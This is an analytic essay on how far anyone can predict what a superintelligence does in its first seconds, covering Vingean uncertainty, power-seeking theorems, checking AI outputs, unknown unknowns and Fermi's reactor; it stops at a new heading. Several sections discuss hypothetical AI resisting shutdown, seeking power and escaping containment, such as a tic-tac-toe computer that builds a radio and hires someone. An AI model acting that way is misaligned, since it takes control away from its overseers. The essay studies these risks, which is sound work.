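Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defends looking at the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, because a method that handles the worst case handles the others. He grants that programmers can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. The impossibility results also concern the worst case, so they are good reasons not to expect one method to work for every system, but they give us little reason to give up on a particular one.

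The theorem doesn't apply to predictions about the first seconds, because they have a time limit. No general procedure can determine whether a program will ever do something, but we can find out whether it will do it within its first trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. The remaining difficulties are practical. The forecaster needs an exact copy of the program, a computer about as fast as the original's, and exactly the input that the original will receive, including the replies of any people or machines it contacts. Running the copy also means running a superintelligence, so the events the forecaster wants to predict would already happen during the test.

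For some programs, the only way to learn the exact result is to run every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. But Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that people can predict the large-scale behavior of some such systems using a simpler model that leaves out the small details. A forecaster may likewise be able to predict where a superintelligence's actions will lead without knowing what those actions will be.

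### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

Vinge once tried to write a story about a person made more intelligent by technology, and the editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out in detail what a much cleverer character would think of, but can still write that the character wins.

Vingean uncertainty is the name for this combination. As we become surer that an agent is more capable than we are, we become less confident about its next action and more confident about the result. Chess ratings let us put numbers on both halves. If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

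1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91. A gap of 800 points, roughly that between a strong club player and a world champion, gives 0.99.

Suppose a spectator guesses the champion's moves correctly 60 percent of the time, which would be impressive for an amateur. If the guesses are independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is 0.6^40, or about once in 750 million games. Even a much better guesser would rarely predict every move in a game.

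| Chance of guessing each move | Five moves in a row | 40 moves in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 percent | 7.8 percent | about 1 in 750 million |
| 90 percent | 59 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 67 percent |

The spectator can almost always predict who will win but can rarely predict every move, even though the moves produce the win. Suppose that before each move, the spectator writes down how likely the champion is to play each legal move, and a computer program picks its own moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator is equally unsure what the champion and the program will do next, but expects the champion to beat a good opponent and the program to lose. If a move looked unlikely, the spectator concludes that it is probably better than it seemed when the champion plays it, but probably a blunder when the program does. This is because the spectator knows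 that the champion chooses moves well, which the probabilities for single moves don't show.

The table suggests that a forecaster may have a fair chance of guessing the first step in a superintelligence's first seconds, but very little chance of guessing a long plan. It also suggests that a prediction of the outcome could be far more likely to be right than either guess.

### What changes outside the chessboard

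Spectators can be confident about who will win a chess game because they know that both players want to win. Suppose instead that a spectator thinks a powerful chess program is equally likely to be trying to win or to lose. Its expected score is then about a half, however strong it is, because a program trying to lose can simply resign. Greater ability makes the result more extreme but no easier to predict. People who do not know a superintelligence's goals are in a similar position.

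Chess also starts from a fair position. A world champion with only a king left will lose to a beginner who has a queen and knows the standard checkmate. Greater ability decides the result only when better moves can still change it, so a prediction about how the first seconds will turn out has to include what the AI controls at the start.

People also know all the rules of chess, but they don't know everything about how the world works. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if a human mind cannot cover all its possible strategies in advance. In a narrow enough game, people can cover them all. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But a computer that plays tic-tac-toe is a physical object. The entry describes a hypothetical one that switches its transistors to form a radio, gets onto the internet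 and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. If a computer could do that, the rules of tic-tac-toe would no longer limit its strategies.

An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts we do not know, so that we would not recognize its plan as good even if we saw it. Arbital's example is cooling a house in the eleventh century. People then might have understood a scheme to run cold river water over the walls. But they would have had no reason to think an air conditioner would work if they had seen only a sketch of one, without a demonstration or explanation.

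Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's arguments on both sides. The arguments against predictability are that some domains are rich and poorly understood, human psychology being the usual example, and that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of people in the twentieth, although both belonged to the same species. The argument for predictability is that other domains are well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions precisely enough to say that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. I think these arguments are compatible.

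Predicting that a superintelligence will not break a well-tested physical law is much safer than predicting that it will not talk its operator into something.

Several of Vinge's readers rejected his "opaque wall" for related reasons, in 1998 replies published together as *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. Bostrom pointed out that Vinge's claim was a strong one, because it meant that people lacked knowledge of the world after superintelligence and could not obtain it. In that case, they would have no reason to try to make things go well. He predicted that a superintelligence would begin to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several superintelligences competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behavior. He also argued that since people would create the first superintelligence, they would probably choose its values,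 so a forecaster could list the likely values and ask what world each would lead to.

That last prediction depends on the creators succeeding. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but thought this would take a serious mistake. Developers now train their models on examples and feedback instead of writing goals into them line by line, which makes such a mistake easier to make and harder to notice. Bostrom also admitted that we might know a superintelligence's values and still be unable to predict much about the world it would create. For example, we might know that it wanted as much pleasure as possible but have no idea what arrangement of matter would produce the most.

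The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that predicting means giving some futures more probability than others. The 1996 American presidential election was not certain in advance, but forecasters could give Bill Clinton a much better chance than Bob Dole. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make such predictions about a world with superintelligence. He suggested starting with what physics excludes. Relativity very probably rules out signals faster than light. In 1982, physicists proved from facts available since the 1920s that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. Existing theories may imply more such limits. Nielsen was less hopeful about predicting social and political institutions, which people already struggle to forecast.

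Predictions that rule something out in this way are among the most reliable anyone can make about the first seconds. For example, a message that travels around the Earth's surface to the far side and back takes at least 0.13 seconds at the speed of light, and longer through optical fiber, regardless of the AI's goals. But such predictions still leave an enormous number of possibilities open.

In his reply, Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that a goldfish doesn't understand people because it seems unable to understand anything abstract, whereas people can reason about minds in general, including minds more capable than their own. He expected the view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". His argument about minds is plausible for general principles, but understanding how a kind of mind works is far from enough to know what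 one such mind will do next.

### Goals that almost any agent might share

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. Its designers might have succeeded in giving it a known goal. If people made it by copying a human brain, it might have inherited human motives. And even if its final goals are unknown, a forecaster can look for "convergent instrumental reasons", which are reasons to seek intermediate things that would help with nearly any final goal.

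The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008, that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. The standard example is survival, since an agent that no longer exists can rarely do much for its goals. Other drives are to keep its present goals, gain resources and information, and become more intelligent. Bostrom added that such predictions should become more reliable as agents become more intelligent, because they will be better at seeing what serves their goals. The forecast that the stronger chess player will win is similar in that respect.

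Bostrom allows exceptions to his forecast that an AI will try to protect its goals. An AI that can copy itself may not care whether one particular copy survives, provided that something with its goals does. It may even change its goals deliberately, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. The forecast could therefore fit an AI that resists being shut down, one that cooperates, or one that does nothing for the first minute.

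Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to make part of the argument mathematical. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms, and it stays wherever it goes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its reward avoids shutdown. The general theorem compares two choices, where the first leads to every option the second does, up to a relabeling of the states, and possibly to more. Among all the ways to arrange a given set of rewards across the states, at least as many favor the first choice as favor the second. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

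Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that instrumental convergence does not support a forecast that superintelligent agents will disempower humanity. He separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A forecast of catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering everyone else. Avoiding shutdown does not by itself imply that an agent would go that far.

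Thorstad's second objection is that the counting depends on how we describe the choices. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three rooms, assigning rewards at random puts the highest reward in Dreamland 97 percent of the time. Either most agents would choose to count sheep, which gives designers an easy remedy, or sensible agents would treat all the dream states as much the same, which makes the number of states a poor guide to what they will choose.

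Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about any actual agent from the shuffled rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If those four numbers are shuffled, 18 of the 24 arrangements favor a crime, yet nobody would conclude that he had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing. An AI's values will likewise come from its training.

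This argument works well against anyone who treats the count as a probability. It does not show that training will produce good values. For that, Thorstad also assumes that a superintelligence trained on reasonable data would learn enough about morality to avoid the worst outcomes. He can accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The disagreement is about which of these possible agents training is likely to produce, and a theorem about shuffled rewards doesn't address that question.

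Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly answers an earlier version of the criticism, made in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position allows everything that another does and more, any agent that maximizes its expected utility will do at least as well in the first position, whatever it wants. To that extent, power is useful for nearly any goal. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the result may give no forecast.

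He proves this with an example that has four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent eliminate one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers A, which guarantees it a good result, while B gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of a good result, compared with 1/3 under A. Nobody can say which option gives more power, or which one an unknown agent will take, without knowing something about what such agents usually want.

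Tarsney finds the forecast much stronger in one case, where an agent could gain near-certain control over almost any outcome. That control would serve almost any goal, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they had to give up too much to get it or already expected to do very well without it. He thinks the usefulness of power may not help much in predicting what AI will do in a world where many powerful parties check one another. The forecast therefore depends on how much an AI can gain by seeking power, which forecasters also have to predict.

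Researchers also disagree about individual items on the list. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with random desires are biased toward keeping those desires, as Bostrom conjectured, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Survival and keeping options open have firmer support, at least as tendencies, but neither is precise enough to predict what an AI will do in its first second.

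### Checking an answer nobody could foresee

People sometimes don't need to predict a superintelligence's work if they can check it before acting on it. A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how much easier checking can be than predicting.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity that can be calculated at every input. If it is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number at every input, then no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

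On July 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The counterexample is a map with three inputs and three outputs. The mathematician Terence Tao explained it a day later on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Its determinant is −2 everywhere, and it sends three different inputs to the same output. Anyone can check part of this by hand. If the inputs are *x*, *y* and *z*, one of the three outputs is

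2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

One of the three outputs is 0 at (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The other two outputs also agree at these points, and checking the determinant takes only a little more algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a computer-checked verification dated the same day as the announcement.

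Finding the map was harder. Its determinant could have contained 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them had to cancel. (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip.) A general map of this kind has only 120 adjustable numbers in each of its three parts, so Tao thought anyone was highly unlikely to find such an example by brute force. Yampolskiy's second step holds exactly here, because anyone who had predicted Fable's full answer would have disproved the conjecture themselves.

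However, the counterexample was not strongly uncontainable, because mathematicians recognized it as correct as soon as they saw it and soon understood why it works. Tao explains it with a fact from school algebra. A cubic expression with three different roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. This is why three inputs share one output.

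The check was so easy because the conjecture stated exactly what would count as a counterexample. A program from a superintelligence would have the same advantage if it came with a proof that it met an exact specification, since a simple proof checker can verify the proof without knowing how anyone found it. Few plans for acting in the world come with such a specification. Someone who received the design of an unfamiliar protein would be closer to the eleventh-century householder with the sketch of an air conditioner, and might have to make the protein to learn what it does. A computer can check Fable's map in a fraction of a second, but a person needs at least several minutes. A check could therefore stop a bad action in the first seconds only if people had written the test and connected it beforehand.

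## Can unknown unknowns be given a probability?

An unknown unknown is a possibility that the forecaster has not thought of and so has not assigned a probability. People can write a test only for an action they have thought of. A list of what a superintelligence might do in its first seconds may leave out what it actually does, and rereading the list will not reveal the gap.

Unknown unknowns involve a deeper kind of ignorance than not knowing the odds. If a bag holds 30 red balls and 70 blue ones, the chance of drawing a red ball is 30 percent. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called cases with measurable odds "risk". He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the odds, as with a bag of red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes similarly wrote in 1937 that people had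 no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. But Keynes could still have listed the possible prices. Suppose instead that someone reaches into a bag that they believe holds only balls, and touches a frog. They had never considered that the bag might hold a frog, so they had not estimated the probability at all.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this limited awareness. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative, and the effect on the climate played no part in the decision. A more ordinary example is someone who forgets to think about their health when choosing a career. Steele and Stefánsson treat these cases alike, because a forgotten possibility affects a decision no more than one that nobody has ever imagined.

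*Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts advanced AI with medicine. People who assess a new drug already know to look for liver damage, and mostly need to find out how likely it is at a given dose. With advanced AI, assessors also have to work out which harms to look for.

### None of the above

The simplest remedy is to add "none of the above" as the last entry on the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. The rules of probability allow it. If the other entries add up to 95 percent, the catch-all gets 5 percent, but that number is hard to update when evidence comes in.

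Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times in a row, and we have considered only a fair coin and a weighted one that lands heads 70 percent of the time. If we first thought the two equally likely, we now give the weighted coin a probability of 99.9 percent. But we left out a coin with two heads, which most people would suspect and which makes the result about 1,250 times as likely as the weighted coin does.

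Suppose we had included a catch-all and given it a probability of 1 percent at the start. To update that figure, we need to know how likely 20 heads in a row would be if the catch-all were true. That probability is 1 for a two-headed coin, which would raise the catch-all to 96 percent, and 0 for a coin that always alternates between heads and tails, which would lower the catch-all to 0. "None of the above" covers both coins and everything else we left out, so we have no number to use. Shimony himself suggested not assigning the catch-all a number.

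The statistician George Barnard raised the underlying problem with his colleague Leonard Savage in an exchange published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and Barnard thought people could never list all the hypotheses that might explain their data.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense if it means every other way the world might be, since nobody can survey all the possibilities and see what remains. They accept a more modest version, which stands for a broad class of things that someone suspects they have missed. A person can think about that class and may have a view on whether it is large, but that view needs some evidence. One possible source is how often people have missed things before.

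### The theories nobody had thought of

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have regularly overlooked rival theories. He was criticizing eliminative inference, in which scientists consider the rival theories, reject all but one and conclude that the survivor is true. This works only if the true theory was among those they considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill raising the same worry much earlier. Mill wrote that a hypothesis might have a thousand equally possible rivals that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

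Stanford contributed historical evidence, which *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarizes. Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused their offspring's features, and did not consider that both might have a common cause, which we now call genes. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on the others around it. August Weismann did not imagine that a specialized cell, such as a skin cell, could contain a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information. Later biologists accepted all three ideas that these capable people had missed. Stanford concluded that today's fundamental theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

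Several philosophers have replied that three scientists are not all of science. Other biologists found the missing ideas fairly soon, and there are now far more scientists to look for the next ones. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford's sample is biased. It contains only theories that scientists later abandoned, because nobody can yet say whether a currently accepted theory has an unimagined rival. He compares this to estimating how common tigers are without being able to say that any place has none. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, argues that the same reasoning defeats itself, because philosophers have also often failed to think of objections to their theories, and Stanford's theory is philosophical. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked doubters to produce a rival explanation so that scientists could judge whether it was serious.

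Ruhmkorff's criticism is a convincing objection to deriving a percentage from Stanford's cases. Those cases still show that experts can overlook the right answer in their own field, which may be enough to matter for forecasts of superintelligence. The best reply to Stanford relies on a large community having decades to find what individuals missed. Forecasters of a fast transition would not have that time, and producing the rival explanation Kitcher asks for might take longer than the transition.

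### Counting surprises

In some situations, people can estimate the chance of a surprise accurately without knowing what it will be. I. J. Good, who later proposed the intelligence explosion, published the method in 1953 and credited its main idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 animals in a forest, and 30 of the species appear in the records exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is

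(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations) = 30/1,000 = 3 percent

To see why, pick one of the 1,000 records at random. Exactly 30 of them are of a species missing from the other 999, so a typical animal in this forest has a 3 percent chance of being new to someone who has seen 999 others. The next animal will be compared with 1,000 records instead of 999, so its chance of being new is almost the same.

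*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI failures. A developer gives an AI agent one task after another and notes each new kind of failure, such as deleting a database or leaking a password. The method computes an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if the developer checks it after every task and stops when it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary statistical test. The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that a session would produce a new kind of failure started at about 15 percent, and it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10 percent.

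So some unknown unknowns can have a well-founded probability, but such work is rare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted safety tests by type of risk, and put 170 under known and understood risks but only two under unknown unknowns.

The estimate also depends on the same process continuing. A naturalist who has studied only a forest has learned little about how many of the animals in the sea will be new. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the rate of new failures could change arbitrarily between one task and the next. They can correct for users setting different tasks from the testers, provided that the testers know how much more common each task will be in real use. But this correction fails for a task that can arise only after the transition, because its frequency in testing is zero, and multiplying zero by any number still gives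 zero. The correction also covers only changes in the tasks, and the AI itself changes during a transition.

The count also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose one session in 100,000 ends in disaster. Testers who run 3,000 sessions have a 97 percent chance of never seeing one, but a company that then runs a million sessions a day should expect ten disasters each day. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

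### The chance that the argument is wrong

When people can't sample an event, they usually argue about it, and the argument may have a flaw that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. Let *X* be a catastrophe and let *A* mean that the argument about its probability is sound. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and these cases do not overlap, so we can add their probabilities:

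P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. This turns the equation into

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall risk is about a thousand times what the report states, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

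A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all received the same scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on them. An argument can also fail in its theory, in the model built on that theory or in the calculation. If each has a 99 percent chance of being good enough, the whole argument has only a 97 percent chance. Ord and colleagues use the formula to examine safety reports on a particle collider.

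The harder number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. The table keeps the report's answer at one in a billion and varies only the two guesses.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
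| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The argument is the same in every row, but the overall risk varies by a factor of a million. "The argument is flawed in some way" is another catch-all, and nobody can calculate what follows from it. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate isn't trustworthy than for producing a good one.

A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million. Two calculations that rely on the same theory of physics are not independent, because both will fail if the theory is wrong.

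The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that disaster is 99 percent likely, but the argument has a one-in-five chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10 percent if it were flawed. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81 percent.

Most estimates of the danger from AI are neither tiny nor close to certain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities of AI disaster "very far from tiny". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that respondents in one of the largest surveys of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Estimates from the 241 language models in that study varied much less, with a median of 10 percent and the middle 90 percent between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence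 about unknown unknowns, since the models probably learned from much the same writing and would miss whatever it leaves out.

When the initial estimate of a risk is 10 percent, a small chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed hardly matters, but a large chance does. If that chance is one in five, and the risk if the reasoning is flawed could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, the overall risk is between 8 and 18 percent, which could be lower or higher than the original 10.

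### When the list grows

Sometimes people discover what they had missed, and then have to find room for it among their existing probabilities. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. Old possibilities may all become less likely, but their probabilities must keep the same ratios to one another. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes the rule as

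π₁(*E*) / π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*) / π₀(*F*)

where *E* and *F* are any two old possibilities, π₀ gives their probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them afterward.

For example, suppose an engineer thinks a power cut was caused by a storm (60 percent), a worn-out part (30 percent) or a mistake by staff (10 percent). A colleague suggests sabotage, which she had not considered and now thinks 20 percent likely. Under the rule, she scales the others down to 48, 24 and 8 percent, so a storm is still twice as likely as a worn-out part.

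Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule fails when the new possibility affects how we should interpret evidence we already have. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone points out that they may be planning your surprise party. You now reasonably think an affair is less likely compared with friendship, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed. Physicists who first heard of special relativity likewise had to reconsider what they believed about measurements of the speed of light.

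Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, reject the fixed ratios for another reason, which is that a discovery teaches people something about how much they had been missing. The engineer who had overlooked sabotage might reasonably wonder what else she had missed. Karni and Vierø's 2013 paper left out this awareness of one's own unawareness, but their later work added it, according to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024).

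People can also allow for discoveries before they make them. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this on close to the necessary scale, and a policymaker may be fairly sure that it would have side effects she can't name. She might prefer spraying in every case she can describe but still decide against it. Suppose she gives those cases a 90 percent chance and values spraying, compared with not spraying, at +10 in them and −100 in the remaining 10 percent. The average is 9 − 10 = −1. If she gave the remaining cases only 5 percent, it would be +4.5. Her decision depends on the probability and the value she assigns to outcomes she can't describe.

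### A range or a best guess?

If nobody can justify a single number for the catch-all, a forecaster could use a range, known as an imprecise probability. For example, they might say that the chance of an unlisted problem is between 1 and 20 percent, and decline to pick a figure within that range.

The main argument for doing so is that a single number chosen on little evidence often reflects how the forecaster happened to frame the question. Suppose all we know about a takeoff is that it will last between one day and 1,000 days. If we treat every length in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than ten days is about 1 percent. If we instead treat 1 to 10 days, 10 to 100 days and 100 to 1,000 days as equally likely, the chance is 33 percent, and nothing we know favors one method over the other.

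But ranges can make decisions hard. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if an unlisted problem arose. It is worth buying if the chance of the problem is above 5 percent. A common rule for imprecise probabilities rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. With a range of 1 to 20 percent, the rule permits both buying and not buying. It would still permit both if the price fell to $900,000, whereas a forecaster whose best guess was exactly 5 percent would go from being indifferent to buying.

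Those who favor best guesses point out that people have to choose anyway. Someone who buys the precaution acts as if the chance were above 5 percent, so they might as well state a number that others can criticize. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that doing nothing is also an option, so people often have to work with rough and contested probabilities. Defenders of ranges reply that the buyer may have had other reasons, such as a duty to the people at risk, and that a number someone picks under pressure may not be what they believe.

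A range describes ignorance about a catch-all better than a single number does, but its endpoints are no easier to justify. If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10 percent, it is also too weak to support an upper limit of 20 percent. The most useful figure for the buyer is 5 percent, the probability at which the decision changes. People can sometimes judge that a probability is well above or below such a threshold even when they can't defend an exact value.

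### Which way do surprises point?

People on both sides of the debate about AI appeal to unknown unknowns. Some say that because nobody can list all the ways a superintelligence could do harm, the danger must be greater than any list suggests. Others say we should not believe any detailed story of disaster, because nobody can foresee what will happen.

The claim that the danger must be greater holds if someone estimates it by listing the ways an AI could escape control and adding up their probabilities, because any route they missed can only raise the total. It need not hold for an overall estimate, which may already allow for surprises. Suppose an analyst puts the danger at 10 percent across all the futures she has considered, then realizes there is a 30 percent chance of a future she has not considered. The total rises to 22 percent if half of the futures she missed are disastrous, but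 falls to 7.6 percent if only 2 percent are. Unknown unknowns increase the danger only if those futures are worse on average than the ones she considered.

Past surprises have been both good and bad. Steele and Stefánsson give three examples. Early industrialists did not foresee that their factories would warm the planet. Iceland chose hydropower without knowing about one of its large advantages. In the 1920s, Australians released a foreign moth to eat an invasive cactus, which could have gone badly, but the moth wiped out the cactus. They add that other animals brought to Australia to control pests did much less good. Nobody has a fair sample of such cases from which to calculate how often surprises are good or bad.

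A superintelligence would also differ from a forest or a cactus because it could look for possibilities that people had missed. If its goals conflicted with theirs, it would have reason to choose one of them, which is the worry behind cognitive uncontainability. It might use the same ability to find remedies nobody had thought of if its goals were good. Whether the surprises are mostly good or bad therefore depends heavily on what the AI wants, which we can't learn by counting past surprises.

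Critics of detailed stories are right that a story with many steps is unlikely to be correct throughout, like a long run of guessed chess moves, and that unforeseen interruptions make it less likely still. But its ending can be probable, as the champion's win was. If there were 20 independent routes to disaster, each 2 percent likely, there would be a 33 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Refuting one route would only lower that to 32 percent. Detailed stories of safety are also unlikely to be correct throughout, because they need many safeguards to all work as intended.

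Unknown unknowns most weaken arguments by elimination, which people on both sides of the debate use. An engineer may argue that a system is safe because every way out of it is blocked, while a pessimist may argue that disaster is nearly certain because every proposed safety method fails. Both have to assume that their list is complete, but neither can show that it is.

They can avoid that assumption by finding something every route needs, including routes nobody has thought of. If an AI has no physical means of sending a signal out of a building, no plan that depends on sending one can work. The engineer then has to defend only one claim, about the building, and can apply the flawed-argument formula to it. The pessimist would need a similar claim about every possible safety method, such as a proof that none could work without a test whose failure people could not survive.

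## What happened when scientists had to predict a trial they could not repeat?

Physicists have several times had to make predictions like this about their own work, when a bad enough failure would have left nobody a second chance. They left good records of what they predicted, how much margin for error they thought they had, and what happened.

### The reactor in Chicago

A nuclear reactor has a threshold that physicists can calculate. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. The reproduction factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A larger reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so *k* rises as people add material.

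Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in late 1942 by stacking graphite and lumps of uranium in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the organizers accepted a site in the middle of the campus after Fermi assured them that an accident was very unlikely.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team located the threshold before reaching it. Every night they left indium foil near the center of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that activity. In theory, the result falls to zero at the threshold, where *k* reaches 1. It was 229 at the 29th layer, 70 at the 45th, 25 at the 51st and 9.5 at the 54th. A straight line through the last two values reaches zero at about the 56th layer, and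 the team stopped at the 57th. While they built the pile, they kept the reaction switched off with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and any one strip was enough to do this.

On December 2 they pulled the cadmium out. *k* rose to about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly once a minute. It grew this slowly because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium emerge late, some by almost a minute. Physicists had known about these delayed neutrons since 1939. If every neutron had emerged at once, a generation would have lasted about a thousandth of a second, and the reaction would have doubled every 1.2 seconds, growing by a factor of about 4 × 10^15 in a minute. The slow growth gave the team time to watch the meters and move a rod by hand. When the power reached about half a watt, the automatic safety rods slid in and ended the first run.

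The forecast did contain an error. Fermi found that experiments with smaller piles had underestimated *k* for these materials by about 0.003 or 0.004. That is at least five times the final excess of 0.0006, and about half of 0.0065, the excess at which the reaction no longer needs the delayed neutrons and can run away within seconds. The team had planned a full sphere, but the pile reached its threshold before they finished it. Builders who trusted the earlier figures and completed the sphere without measuring would have gone well past their target.

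### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

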